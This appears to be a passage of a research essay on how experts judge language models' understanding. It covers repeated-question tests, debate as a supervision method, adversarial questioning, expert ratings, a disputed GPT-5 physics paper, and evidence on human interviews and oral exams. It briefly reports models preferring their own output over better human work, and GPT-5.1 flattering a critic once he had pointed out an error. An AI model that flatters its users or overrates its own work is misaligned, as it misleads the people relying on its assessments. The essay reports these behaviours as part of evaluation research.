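The top five models averaged about 97% on a single try and 86% on all sixteen. If their errors had been random, 97% accuracy would have given 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Among the top twelve, most of the question families with any failure had only one question that the model missed, and it answered the other three correctly every time.

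Repeating a question can therefore reveal an unstable answer, but if the model always gets that question right, only a variant will reveal a nearby blind spot. An expert who asks about the island once, in one wording, won't discover either problem.

The results also explain how two careful experts could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Suppose each asks 30 different questions about groundwater, and the model has a 97% chance of answering each correctly. About 40% of such conversations will contain no errors, so one expert may report a flawless conversation and the other an absurd mistake, although the model was equally good in both.

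The exact percentages don't transfer to a specialist's conversation. The researchers kept only questions that some model had failed. Of those questions, 58% included an image, and visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the sixteen-answer standard.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability, because they solved nearly every family at least once in sixteen tries. That standard is too generous, since someone with a one-in-five chance of guessing right on each try would meet it 97% of the time. The models' high scores on a single try are better evidence that they usually have the ability.

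### Debate before a judge

An expert can have one model look for faults in another's case instead of inventing every challenge alone. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than people, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. For the salty wells, one model would argue for seawater and the other for ancient brine. Because someone assigns the sides beforehand, neither model can pick a side to match the hydrologist's view, and each can help its own case by pointing out what the other has left out.

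An ordinary conversation with a language model has no opposing adviser to argue against the model's answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in what researchers call consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer and a judge asks questions.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in 2023, using debates written by people. According to Mester's *Arguing for the Truth?*, the judges couldn't read the passage the questions were about, so they relied on the arguments and on excerpts the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. When Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, against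 a baseline of 60%, according to Longterm Wiki. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

In both experiments the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Later work removed that advantage and got weaker results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. But there were two options, so guessing would give 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would make the 95% interval around 57.6% run from about 48% to 68%. Debate seems to have weakened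 some misconceptions, but it isn't clear that the judges ended up better than chance.

Debate may still help judges who hold strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged disputed claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after debate. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' (2025) *Confirmation bias*, 192 lay participants questioned a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Those who had first read its arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people who exchanged more than one message with a model about a factual question were less likely to get it right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations.

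None of these experiments had specialists judge questions in their own field. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that researchers usually choose non-experts to see whether debate can raise them to an expert's level. A hydrologist judging a debate about hydrology could check many of the claims from memory, so debate might help them more than it helps non-experts, or it might add little to what they already know. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge treats criticism as a reason to verify something rather than taking the critic's word for it.

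A correct verdict in a debate shows which answer about the wells is right, but not whether either model understands groundwater. The model assigned the wrong answer may understand groundwater well and argue badly because its case is bad. To judge understanding, the hydrologist can use the specific objections raised in the debate, checking them and turning them into new questions.

### When the expert hunts for failure

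Adversarial questioning has the opposite bias to a pleasant conversation, because an expert who expects a model to fail can keep asking until it does. Suppose a model that understands groundwater answers 97% of trap questions correctly, and one that doesn't answers 80% correctly. An expert who asks up to 100 questions and stops at the first error will find one in the better model 95% of the time and in the worse model practically always. Finding one error is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model understands groundwater. If the expert asked all 100 questions and counted the errors, the better model would make about 3 and the worse one about 20, and the expert would almost never mistake one for the other by chance.

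Selective publication adds to the problem. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting widely shared social media posts of models failing at simple things, and one of their criteria for a question was "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the posts don't show how often a model fails, because people tend to share embarrassing failures, much as they write essays about conversations that went astonishingly well.

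Traps can also catch people who understand the subject. Four people attempted each of Kelly and colleagues' 315 candidate questions, without a calculator or web search, and got 80.3% right. One question was about an event that had never happened, and three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty. The researchers removed questions that fewer than three people solved, and accuracy on the rest was 90.8%. But they never gave people the variants or repeated a question, so nobody knows how people would score on the sixteen-answer standard.

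People are inconsistent too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave matching answers to reworded questions about values about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people on everyday problems, such as where Chicago is relative to someone who was facing it and then turned right, and later repeated the problems they had got wrong. Their first and second answers were moderately consistent, so some of the errors were not just lapses of attention. A hydrologist who treats every inconsistency or simple mistake as proof that a model understands nothing would have to say the same about many people.

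Putting the same adversarial questions to human experts helps in interpreting a model's failures. If 12 of 20 practising hydrologists explain how to measure the porosity of the water table without objecting that it is a surface and has no porosity, the question mostly tests alertness to odd wording, and a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand groundwater. *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021) proposed trying questions on a representative sample of people before using them on machines, and having several graders mark the human answers to see whether they agree. For a specialist subject, both the people answering and the graders should be specialists.

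Even with human controls, judges can still be tempted to read too much into one strange error. If a colleague couldn't count the mugs in a photograph, we would doubt everything else they said, because in people such a failure usually comes with others. Models often make this kind of error without the other failures we would expect in a person. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question that were hardest for people tended to be easier for models, and vice versa. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

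Mancoridis and colleagues' argument applies to failure as well as success. If a correct definition doesn't show that a model can do everything a person who gave it could do, a silly mistake doesn't show that the model lacks every ability a person who made it would lack. Lin suggests asking which tasks a system can reliably perform, which guards against both errors. A model that misreads a diagram of an aquifer may be unreliable with diagrams but still reason correctly about wells described in words.

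An expert who questions a model adversarially needs a fixed set of questions, with answers, written before the test. The expert then can't change the next question because the model got the last one right, or drop a question that it answered well. Human hydrologists and a weaker model can take the same test, and the expert can repeat it in fresh chats. Publishing the questions spoils them for testing later models that train on them, so Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of theirs.

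In open conversation, an expert can use an odd answer to choose the next question, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. For example, if the model tells a hydrologist that a layer of clay always makes an aquifer confined, the hydrologist can write several new cases with clay above the sand, some confined and some not, and give them to both colleagues and the model. Short questions can't replace graded samples of real work, however.

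## Expert verdicts checked against known answers and later results

Experts can agree with one another, ignore compliments and judge blind, and still be wrong about a model. Researchers can check experts' verdicts against correct answers or later results, as Eleos did when it compared Mythos Preview's stated preferences with its choices. Adversarial test sets also include correct answers, but researchers use them to test the model rather than the expert judging it.

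### Mathematicians who rated each reply

Expert verdicts are easier to check in mathematics because a proof is either correct or not. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked people ranging from undergraduates to professors to prove undergraduate-level theorems with a model's help. Participants used a different model for each of three problems, without knowing which was which, then rated every reply from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and for helpfulness. The study collected 25 entries and 261 exchanges. GPT-4 was the best of the models, but all of them date from early 2023 or before, so their scores are out of date.

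The two ratings had a correlation of 0.83, so either one predicts about 69% of the variation in the other (0.83 squared). The same person gave both ratings, so some of that agreement may come from a general impression of the reply.

The ratings for correctness and helpfulness sometimes differed. One participant gave a GPT-4 reply 2 for correctness, meaning it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named the theorem the proof needed. Other replies were completely correct but only moderately helpful, often because they were far too long. An expert can therefore be right that a model is useful even when its mathematics is wrong.

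Participants also misjudged whether replies were correct. Before each problem, they said how confident they were that they could solve it alone. Some who had little confidence later rated a wrong reply as completely correct. Collins and colleagues give examples but don't report how often this happened, and they suggest that a future study send the transcripts to outside graders.

Three mathematicians on the team also questioned GPT-4 freely, and their conclusions sound quite different. Wenda Li tested it on Chebyshev's inequality, which puts an upper limit of 1/k² on the chance that a random quantity lies at least k standard deviations from its average. The proof requires k to be positive. Li asked whether the proof still held for five values of k, including √2 − 1 and √2 − 2. GPT-4 answered correctly for all five, recognising that the proof fails for √2 − 2, which is negative. The question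 is a good test because the inequality itself is still true for that value (1/k² is about 2.9, and no probability exceeds 1), so GPT-4 had to follow the proof and not just the result. Li concluded that in a couple of simple cases GPT-4 showed mathematical understanding beyond memorisation.

William Hart, a number theorist, asked it to prove that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …)))

Hart suggested working inwards one square root at a time, which gives 3 = √(1 + 2 × 4), 4 = √(1 + 3 × 5) and 5 = √(1 + 4 × 6) and makes the pattern clear, but GPT-4 made algebraic errors on every attempt. He concluded that it had little or no ability to solve unfamiliar problems that needed planning, and that school algebra often held it back more than the depth of the mathematics did. The third mathematician, Timothy Gowers, found some answers hard to dismiss as parroting, but also found "justifications" with obvious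 flaws.

Hart and Li disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Because each problem had a known answer, readers can see that Li tested whether GPT-4 could follow an assumption through a standard proof, while Hart tested whether it could build an unfamiliar proof. Both might be right, which readers could not have known from the verdicts "it understands" and "it doesn't" alone.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

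Experts often have to judge something before anyone knows the answer, such as whether a proposed experiment will work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked such judgements by having other people run the experiments.

In a 2024 study, 49 researchers in language technology wrote research ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others. Without knowing which ideas came from the model, 79 reviewers from the field read them as written proposals and rated the model's as more novel on average. The reviewers did not talk with the model.

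In the second study, 43 researchers each chose a topic and were randomly assigned an idea from it. Of these ideas, 24 came from the model and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 specialists reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas before and after the experiments.

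| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas clearly led on all four scores before the experiments but finished slightly behind afterwards. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas fell further, since the difference in decline was significant on every score. The second group of reviewers may have been stricter than the first, but that should have lowered the scores of both kinds of idea.

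Poorer execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. The reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the original idea. In six projects, the model had proposed an expensive study with human raters, and researchers used automatic scoring instead. One of these proposals had excited its first reviewers partly because of its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. Leaving out all six projects didn't change the conclusion.

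The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One admitted the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run, or that the proposal had left out an obvious comparison. Many of these weaknesses were already in the proposals, but few of the first reviewers had mentioned them.

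The way the system chose its ideas may have made this worse. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it produced 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If the ranking depends on how good a description looks, a tournament among so many ideas will favour those that look better than they are, an advantage that a person who writes one proposal doesn't have.

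The first reviewers' average scores for human ideas held up well, except for the overall score. Experience had apparently taught them roughly how much to expect from a colleague's proposal, but the same expectations misled them about the model's. They were worse at judging individual ideas. In most cases, their scores correlated only weakly with the second reviewers' scores, and the AI ideas that had most excited them tended to excite the second reviewers less.

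The scores after the experiments are also opinions, though better informed. Novelty shouldn't depend on whether a method works, yet the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point. The second reviewers may have recognised earlier work once they saw the details, or disappointing results may have lowered their other scores. The ideas also concerned only ways of prompting language models, and newer models may propose better ones. The finding about the judges is more likely to hold, because a hydrologist in conversation also judges ideas from their descriptions. A model might propose using the ratio of bromide to chloride to tell whether the salt in the wells comes from the sea or from old brine. This sounds expert, but if the brine is ancient seawater trapped in the rock, its ratio may be nearly the same as the sea's.

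### Real work graded by hand

Experts can ask a model for finished work and grade it, instead of waiting months for an experiment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and staff grade the results by the standard they expect of a colleague.

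In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The graders found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so having them grade one another would have been a poor substitute for the graders.

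The graders had noticed a difference that didn't show up in the benchmark scores. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an article on the previous round of tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain why this can happen. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. A computer can easily check whether a model calculated a figure correctly, but only someone who knows the subject can tell that the figure didn't belong in the summary.

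The gap reflects only one organisation's judgement, and another employer might care less about the things Fable did better. Such judgements also go out of date quickly. In the previous round, in October, the earlier models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%.

Close reading matters as much as expertise. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an Epoch researcher's test, earlier in 2026, of whether models could do his job. The article Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about some data looked acceptable on the surface, but it had so many stylistic and factual problems that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. A specialist in the middle of a conversation rarely has time to read that closely.

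### A physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

In late 2025, physicists argued in public over a result that Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University had developed with GPT-5. Hsu had published the result in *Physics Letters B* and credited the model with the paper's main idea.

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu recommends asking a model about a topic the researcher knows deeply. He asked several models about a paper he had co-written in 2014, and GPT-5 gave what he considered a perfect summary. As he continued the exchange, GPT-5 proposed a new line of research. He used separate copies of models to generate and to verify the steps, and checked the result himself.

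The paper concerns changes to quantum mechanics. The standard theory is linear, which means that the rule for how a system changes does not depend on the system's current state. In a nonlinear theory, it does. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asked whether nonlinear theories are compatible with relativity, which allows no preferred way of slicing spacetime into moments. If two places are too far apart for light to travel between them in time, it shouldn't matter which one a physicist moves forward first. The paper expresses this as

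[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state of the system, and each δ/δσ moves the present forward slightly at one place. The bracket is the difference between doing this at y before x and at x before y. Hsu concluded that nonlinear theories generally fail this condition.

Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London first thought the paper was merely unnecessary, because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown 35 years earlier that nonlinear theories allow signals faster than light. After looking more closely, he updated his post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), to say that the condition tests for the wrong thing. He set out the argument in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by applying the condition to different kinds of theory. In a local theory, what happens at a place depends directly only on conditions there.

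| Theory | Linear? | Local? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum field theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A linear theory with action at a distance | Yes | No | No |
| Steven Weinberg's nonlinear theory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's nonlinear theory | No | No | No |

The last column matches the one for locality and is unrelated to linearity. The condition therefore allows Weinberg's theory, one of the theories Gisin and Polchinski had ruled out.

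Hsu had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that Weinberg's theory passes only if measurements at distant places don't interfere with each other, and argued that nonlinear evolution breaks this assumption. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri replied in *AI's First Physics Paper* that this argument shows only that the assumption might fail. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, gave a proof that local nonlinear theories meet the condition, and called Hsu's central claim incorrect. Hsu had relied partly on his 2014 result, but Diósi pointed out that the theory in that paper was already nonlocal. Hsu made this mistake even though GPT-5 had summarized the 2014 paper perfectly.

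Hsu defended the paper in a reply to Oppenheim, arguing that its condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought and that it rules out Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, which they had designed to avoid faster-than-light effects. Kajuri considered this potentially the paper's most important result, and said he would have been quite impressed if a graduate student had come up with the central idea. But he noted that Hsu had given GPT-5 a big pointer towards that idea, and that the paper had missed a 1994 result that may undermine the whole approach. Hsu answered that the 1994 result concerns a separate problem.

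The critics don't fully agree either. Oppenheim holds that Weinberg's theory violates relativity and that the condition fails to detect this. Diósi accepts that such theories allow faster-than-light signals but argues that their equations still respect relativity. Both reject Hsu's argument, and *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) treats the claim that nonlinear theories typically fail the condition as rebutted.

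Hsu, the models he used as checkers and the journal's referees all missed the error, as did Oppenheim at first. Peter Woit of Columbia University, who was scathing about the paper in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, agreed that finding the flaws took an expert some effort. Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them found the error until he pointed them towards it. GPT-5.1 then replied that his challenge was "exactly the right one". Someone who read only that reply might have thought GPT-5.1 understood the problem very well.

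The case shows that a specialist in careful conversation with a model, and peer reviewers afterwards, can miss an error that a comparison with known theories reveals. It does not show how well GPT-5 understood physics. Hsu did not claim it understood physics as people do, and in Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI* he compares models to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague". Commenting on Woit's post, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote that hundreds of papers by people confuse similar concepts, so the mistake hardly distinguishes GPT-5 from human physicists.

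### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can avoid this kind of dispute about whether an argument is valid by writing the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident the author sounded. Oppenheim suspects that this is partly why mathematicians took up AI sooner than physicists did.

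A proof checker would have caught one of the problems in Hsu's paper, the step from "the assumption might fail" to "the assumption fails". It would have missed the other, because it can verify that the condition was derived correctly but not that the condition tests for locality. People still have to decide whether a formal statement means what they intend. Similarly, a checker could confirm that the forty-to-one rule follows from the densities of fresh and salt water, but not that the groundwater under a particular island behaves as the rule assumes.

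Physicists also have outside checks when a result is a formula rather than a general principle. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for how particles called gluons interact, and another model produced a proof. OpenAI reports that the formula agreed with an established step-by-step method for calculating such interactions, and according to Harvard Gazette (2026), the physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand. Where no such check exists, more depends on the expert's own judgment. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard went through more than 110 drafts of a physics paper with Claude, which he describes in *Vibe physics* as "eager to please". He found his own expertise essential for judging its accuracy.

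A correct proof doesn't settle whether the model that produced it understands the mathematics. Consider a model whose attempts at a certain theorem succeed once in a thousand tries. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts and a checker throws out the failures, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or over 99%. A reader who sees only the successful proof can't distinguish this model from one that succeeded the first time. A judge therefore needs to know how many attempts the model made and how much help it had. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson got a useful step in a proof from GPT-5 in 2025 after a few rounds of exchanges, which he compared, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), to working with a graduate student or colleague. That exchange was partly his own work. A reader of his post *The QMA Singularity* soon suggested a different step that seemed to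 simplify the argument, so even a step that works may not be the most insightful one.

Still, a new theorem proved in a few attempts is strong evidence that a model can apply what it knows, and much better evidence than a fluent conversation about mathematics. It is weaker evidence of the other abilities that make up understanding, such as explaining the proof or spotting an error in someone else's. A mathematician can test some of these with the same checker by removing one of the theorem's assumptions, as Li did, and asking the model whether the theorem still holds. The model has to supply a new proof or a counterexample, and the checker can verify either. But no checker can verify that the model gives a good explanation of why the theorem is true, so the mathematician still has to judge that in conversation.

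## Evidence from oral examinations and job interviews

A mathematician who asks a model to explain its proof is giving it an oral exam. Universities have held oral exams since medieval times, and employers have long used interviews to choose staff. Researchers have compared many of these judgments with later grades, job performance or a second examiner's marks. Their results show how well experts judge people in conversation, which is a useful baseline for how well they might judge a model.

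### Interviews with random answers

In 1979 a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of the impressions they had made in unstructured interviews, where each interviewer asks whatever they like. By the end of medical school and a year of further training, the 50 had done about as well as the students the school had preferred.

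Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) recount this episode in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, where they also tested how little an interviewer needs from the other person. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for one term. Before the predictions, the researchers told each interviewer the student's previous grade average and said it was the best statistical predictor.

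In one group, the interviewee secretly began answering at random halfway through. Interviewers in this group could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions. The interviewee looked at the first letters of the last two words of each question, and answered yes if both came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. So "Do you often miss lectures?" gets a yes and "Do you often skip lectures?" gets a no.

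These interviews went as smoothly as the others. Interviewers rated whether they had learned something valuable on a four-point scale. The average was 3.3 among those who had received random answers, 3.0 among those who had received honest answers to the same kinds of question, and 3.1 among those who had talked freely. The differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that random answers made interviewers less satisfied.

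Predictions made after an interview correlated only 0.31 with the actual grades. When most of the same interviewers predicted the grades of a student they hadn't met, the correlation was 0.61. Using the previous grade average alone would have given 0.65. Dana and colleagues suggest that the interviews gave people a lot of information with little bearing on grades, which weakened the influence of the one useful figure, the previous grade average.

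The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is fairly weak, because the first study had only seven grade averages to predict. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews, and their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (0.28) as without one (0.26).

Viewers were again satisfied with random answers. When the researchers told them that half the recordings contained only random answers, viewers judged 29 of the 32 honest interviews to be honest, but also 19 of the 32 random ones. A verdict of "honest" therefore multiplied the odds that the answers were honest by only 29/19, or about 1.5. The hydrologist's two hours of impressive conversation had the same likelihood ratio.

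Dana and colleagues blame people's ability to make sense of almost anything. They describe a job candidate who had been given the wrong time for her interview and arrived 25 minutes late, thinking she was five minutes early. Her composure impressed the panel, which never asked a question that could have tested that impression.

The judges in these experiments were students, and they were predicting grades, not assessing knowledge. A hydrologist would soon notice random answers about groundwater, because many would be false. The experiments are more relevant to impressions that are harder to check, such as a feeling that the model has good judgement.

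### Structured and unstructured interviews

In a structured interview, every candidate gets much the same questions, and the interviewer scores the answers by a common standard. Researchers measure an interview's validity as the correlation between interviewers' ratings and job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues combined two large reviews in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) and estimated validity at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

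If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, these figures mean that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen candidates will be the better worker about 64% of the time after a structured interview and 56% of the time after an unstructured one. Choosing by coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

Validity also varies between workplaces. The follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives validity levels that interviews should exceed in about nine settings in ten. The level for structured interviews is 0.18, so a fairly poor structured interview does about as well as an average unstructured one. The level for unstructured interviews is −0.01, so they are probably useless in roughly one setting in ten.

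The size of the gap is disputed because it depends on a statistical correction. A study can measure job performance only among people who have the job. If they got it by interviewing well, their interview ratings will be close together, and the correlation between ratings and performance will be lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust the correlation upwards to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews adjusted it too much. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen in some other way, so the range of their ratings should be only slightly narrower.

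Le and Schmidt nearly eliminated the gap when they reanalysed a 1994 review by McDaniel and colleagues using a different correction, according to *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013). But a newer review by Huffcutt and colleagues, which Sackett's group also used, found a large gap both before and after correction.

| Estimate | Structured | Unstructured |
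|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, 1994 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Le and Schmidt's reanalysis of the same data, 2006 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues, 2014, uncorrected | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Huffcutt and colleagues, 2014, corrected | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Structured interviews do better in every row, but selective publication may explain some of their lead. Oh and colleagues report signs that studies with disappointing results for structured interviews are missing from the 1994 data, but no such signs for unstructured interviews. In the same data, unstructured interviews predicted performance in training slightly better than structured ones (0.36 against 0.34), and learning a job is arguably closer to understanding a subject than overall job performance is.

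Bobko, Roth and colleagues call the 2022 ranking of selection methods "flawed and misleading" in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (2025), partly because apparent differences between methods might reflect different amounts of range restriction. Sackett's group had answered earlier criticism in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023). They support correction when researchers have the necessary information, but say that studies often don't report it.

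Structuring interviews probably helps, though nobody knows exactly how much. Even at 0.41, the highest figure in the table for unstructured interviews, an interviewer would identify the better of two candidates only about 63% of the time.

### Oral examinations in medicine

Oral examiners in medicine resemble the hydrologist more than job interviewers do, because they question candidates about their own field and judge the answers. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies of oral examinations in medicine, nursing and related fields. Agreement between examiners, measured by kappa or a similar statistic, ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. After examiners received training or adopted standard questions and scoring, agreement rose from 0.49 to as high as 0.82.

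These figures need some caution because only 15 of the 102 studies reported agreement between examiners. About half the studies had small samples, and most took place in a single institution or specialty. Still, the figures suggest that two specialists who examine the same candidate often disagree unless someone has first settled what to ask and how to mark the answers.

Candidates' manner is one likely reason. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* (Germany, Austria and Switzerland) warns that first impressions can outweigh later ones, that one striking quality can affect how an examiner judges the others, and that liking or disliking a candidate can affect the mark. It is hard to measure how much a confident manner raises marks in an ordinary oral examination, because confident candidates may also know more. The lecture experiments with a lively and a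 flat actor give a clearer measure of the effect of manner because they kept the content fixed.

Torab-Miandoab and colleagues also report that racial disparities in marks shrank after standardisation, and that bias sometimes lowered women's scores, though less so in structured examinations. Some examiners were evidently judging candidates on more than their knowledge.

Oral marks correlated with marks from written papers or practical examinations at between 0.10 and 0.74. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues take this as a sign that oral examinations test distinct skills, such as clinical reasoning and communication. They may be right, but unreliable marks would also produce low correlations, so these figures alone aren't evidence that oral examinations measure something written ones don't.

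The choice of case matters too. A candidate may get a disease they saw last week, and another examiner with another case would reach a different verdict. The review found that an examination needs about 6 to 10 cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80. The cases can be short. In some of the studies, examining 150 students took between 25 and 37.5 hours, or 10 to 15 minutes each. In two hours, the hydrologist could give eight 15-minute examinations on different groundwater problems.

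*AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, points out that even with standard cases, follow-up questions depend on the examiner and on what the candidate has just said. It also says that examiners identify excellent candidates fairly easily but have more trouble telling poor candidates from average ones. A hydrologist may therefore be right about an outstanding model but unreliable in judging a borderline one.

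### How much extra judges help

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of several judges' marks will be. If one judge has a reliability of r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula treats each mark as the sum of a part shared by all the judges and an error specific to that judge. With a single judge, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variation in marks, and the error accounts for 1 − r. Averaging the marks of k judges leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variation due to error by k, because independent errors partly cancel.

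For a single-judge reliability of 0.4, four judges give

(4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 1.6 / 2.2 ≈ 0.73

Six judges would give a reliability of 0.80, the lower end of the range that the medical review found. Each further judge adds less than the one before, and ten would raise it only to 0.87.

The formula assumes that errors are independent between judges. If the judges discuss the candidate before marking, one persuasive judge can pass an error to the rest, and four marks may contain little more information than one. Judges who never meet can still share a bias, such as a liking for fluent speech, and the formula counts the resulting agreement as reliability.

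Suppose understanding accounts for only half of what the judges' marks have in common, and the other half comes from a shared liking for fluency, which is unrelated to understanding in this example. Each judge still has a reliability of 0.4, and four judges together still reach 0.73, but their marks correlate much less closely with understanding.

| Correlation between marks and understanding | One judge | Four judges | Unlimited judges |
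|---|---|---|---|
| Judges share only a view of understanding | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Half of what they share is a liking for fluency | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

One judge without the bias does slightly better than four judges with it.

Judges who mark the same conversation are also all affected by which questions happened to come up. Suppose 40% of the variation in marks comes from understanding, 30% from which questions came up and 30% from the individual judge. If four judges read the same transcript, averaging their marks reduces only the judges' part, from 30 to 7.5. Understanding then accounts for 40 / (40 + 30 + 7.5), or 52%, of the variation in the average mark. If each judge instead examines the candidate on a different case, averaging also reduces the questions' part to 7.5, and understanding accounts for 73%. Four hydrologists would therefore judge a model's understanding more reliably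 if each held a separate conversation with it than if all four read one transcript.

### Examining a model instead of a person

Human judges bring the same weaknesses to conversations with models that they show in oral exams and interviews. People who found random yes-or-no answers informative are unlikely to be stricter with a model whose replies are relevant and well written. Dilution could carry over too, so a hydrologist who knows how often a model has diagnosed past wells correctly might let a pleasant conversation outweigh that record.

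The validity figures for job interviews don't apply to language models. They measure how well interviews predict people's job performance, and no comparable body of research correlates experts' interviews of models with the models' later work. Range restriction may still be a problem. If a hydrologist interviews only the five best models, the differences between them may be too small for a conversation to reveal, even if the same conversation would easily distinguish them from a weak model.

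The largest difference is that a good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. A student who explains a proof well can usually apply it, partly because memorising convincing explanations of a whole subject, with answers to likely follow-up questions, is harder than understanding it. A model has trained on an enormous number of explanations and may give a good one without being able to use the idea.

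Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of students who can apply the forty-to-one rule to a new island explain it well, compared with 10% of those who can't apply it. If an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a student can apply the rule, a good explanation should raise that to 89%. If the figures for models are 98% and 70%, the same explanation should raise it from 50% to only 58%. The examiner would learn more by asking the model to apply the rule to a new island.

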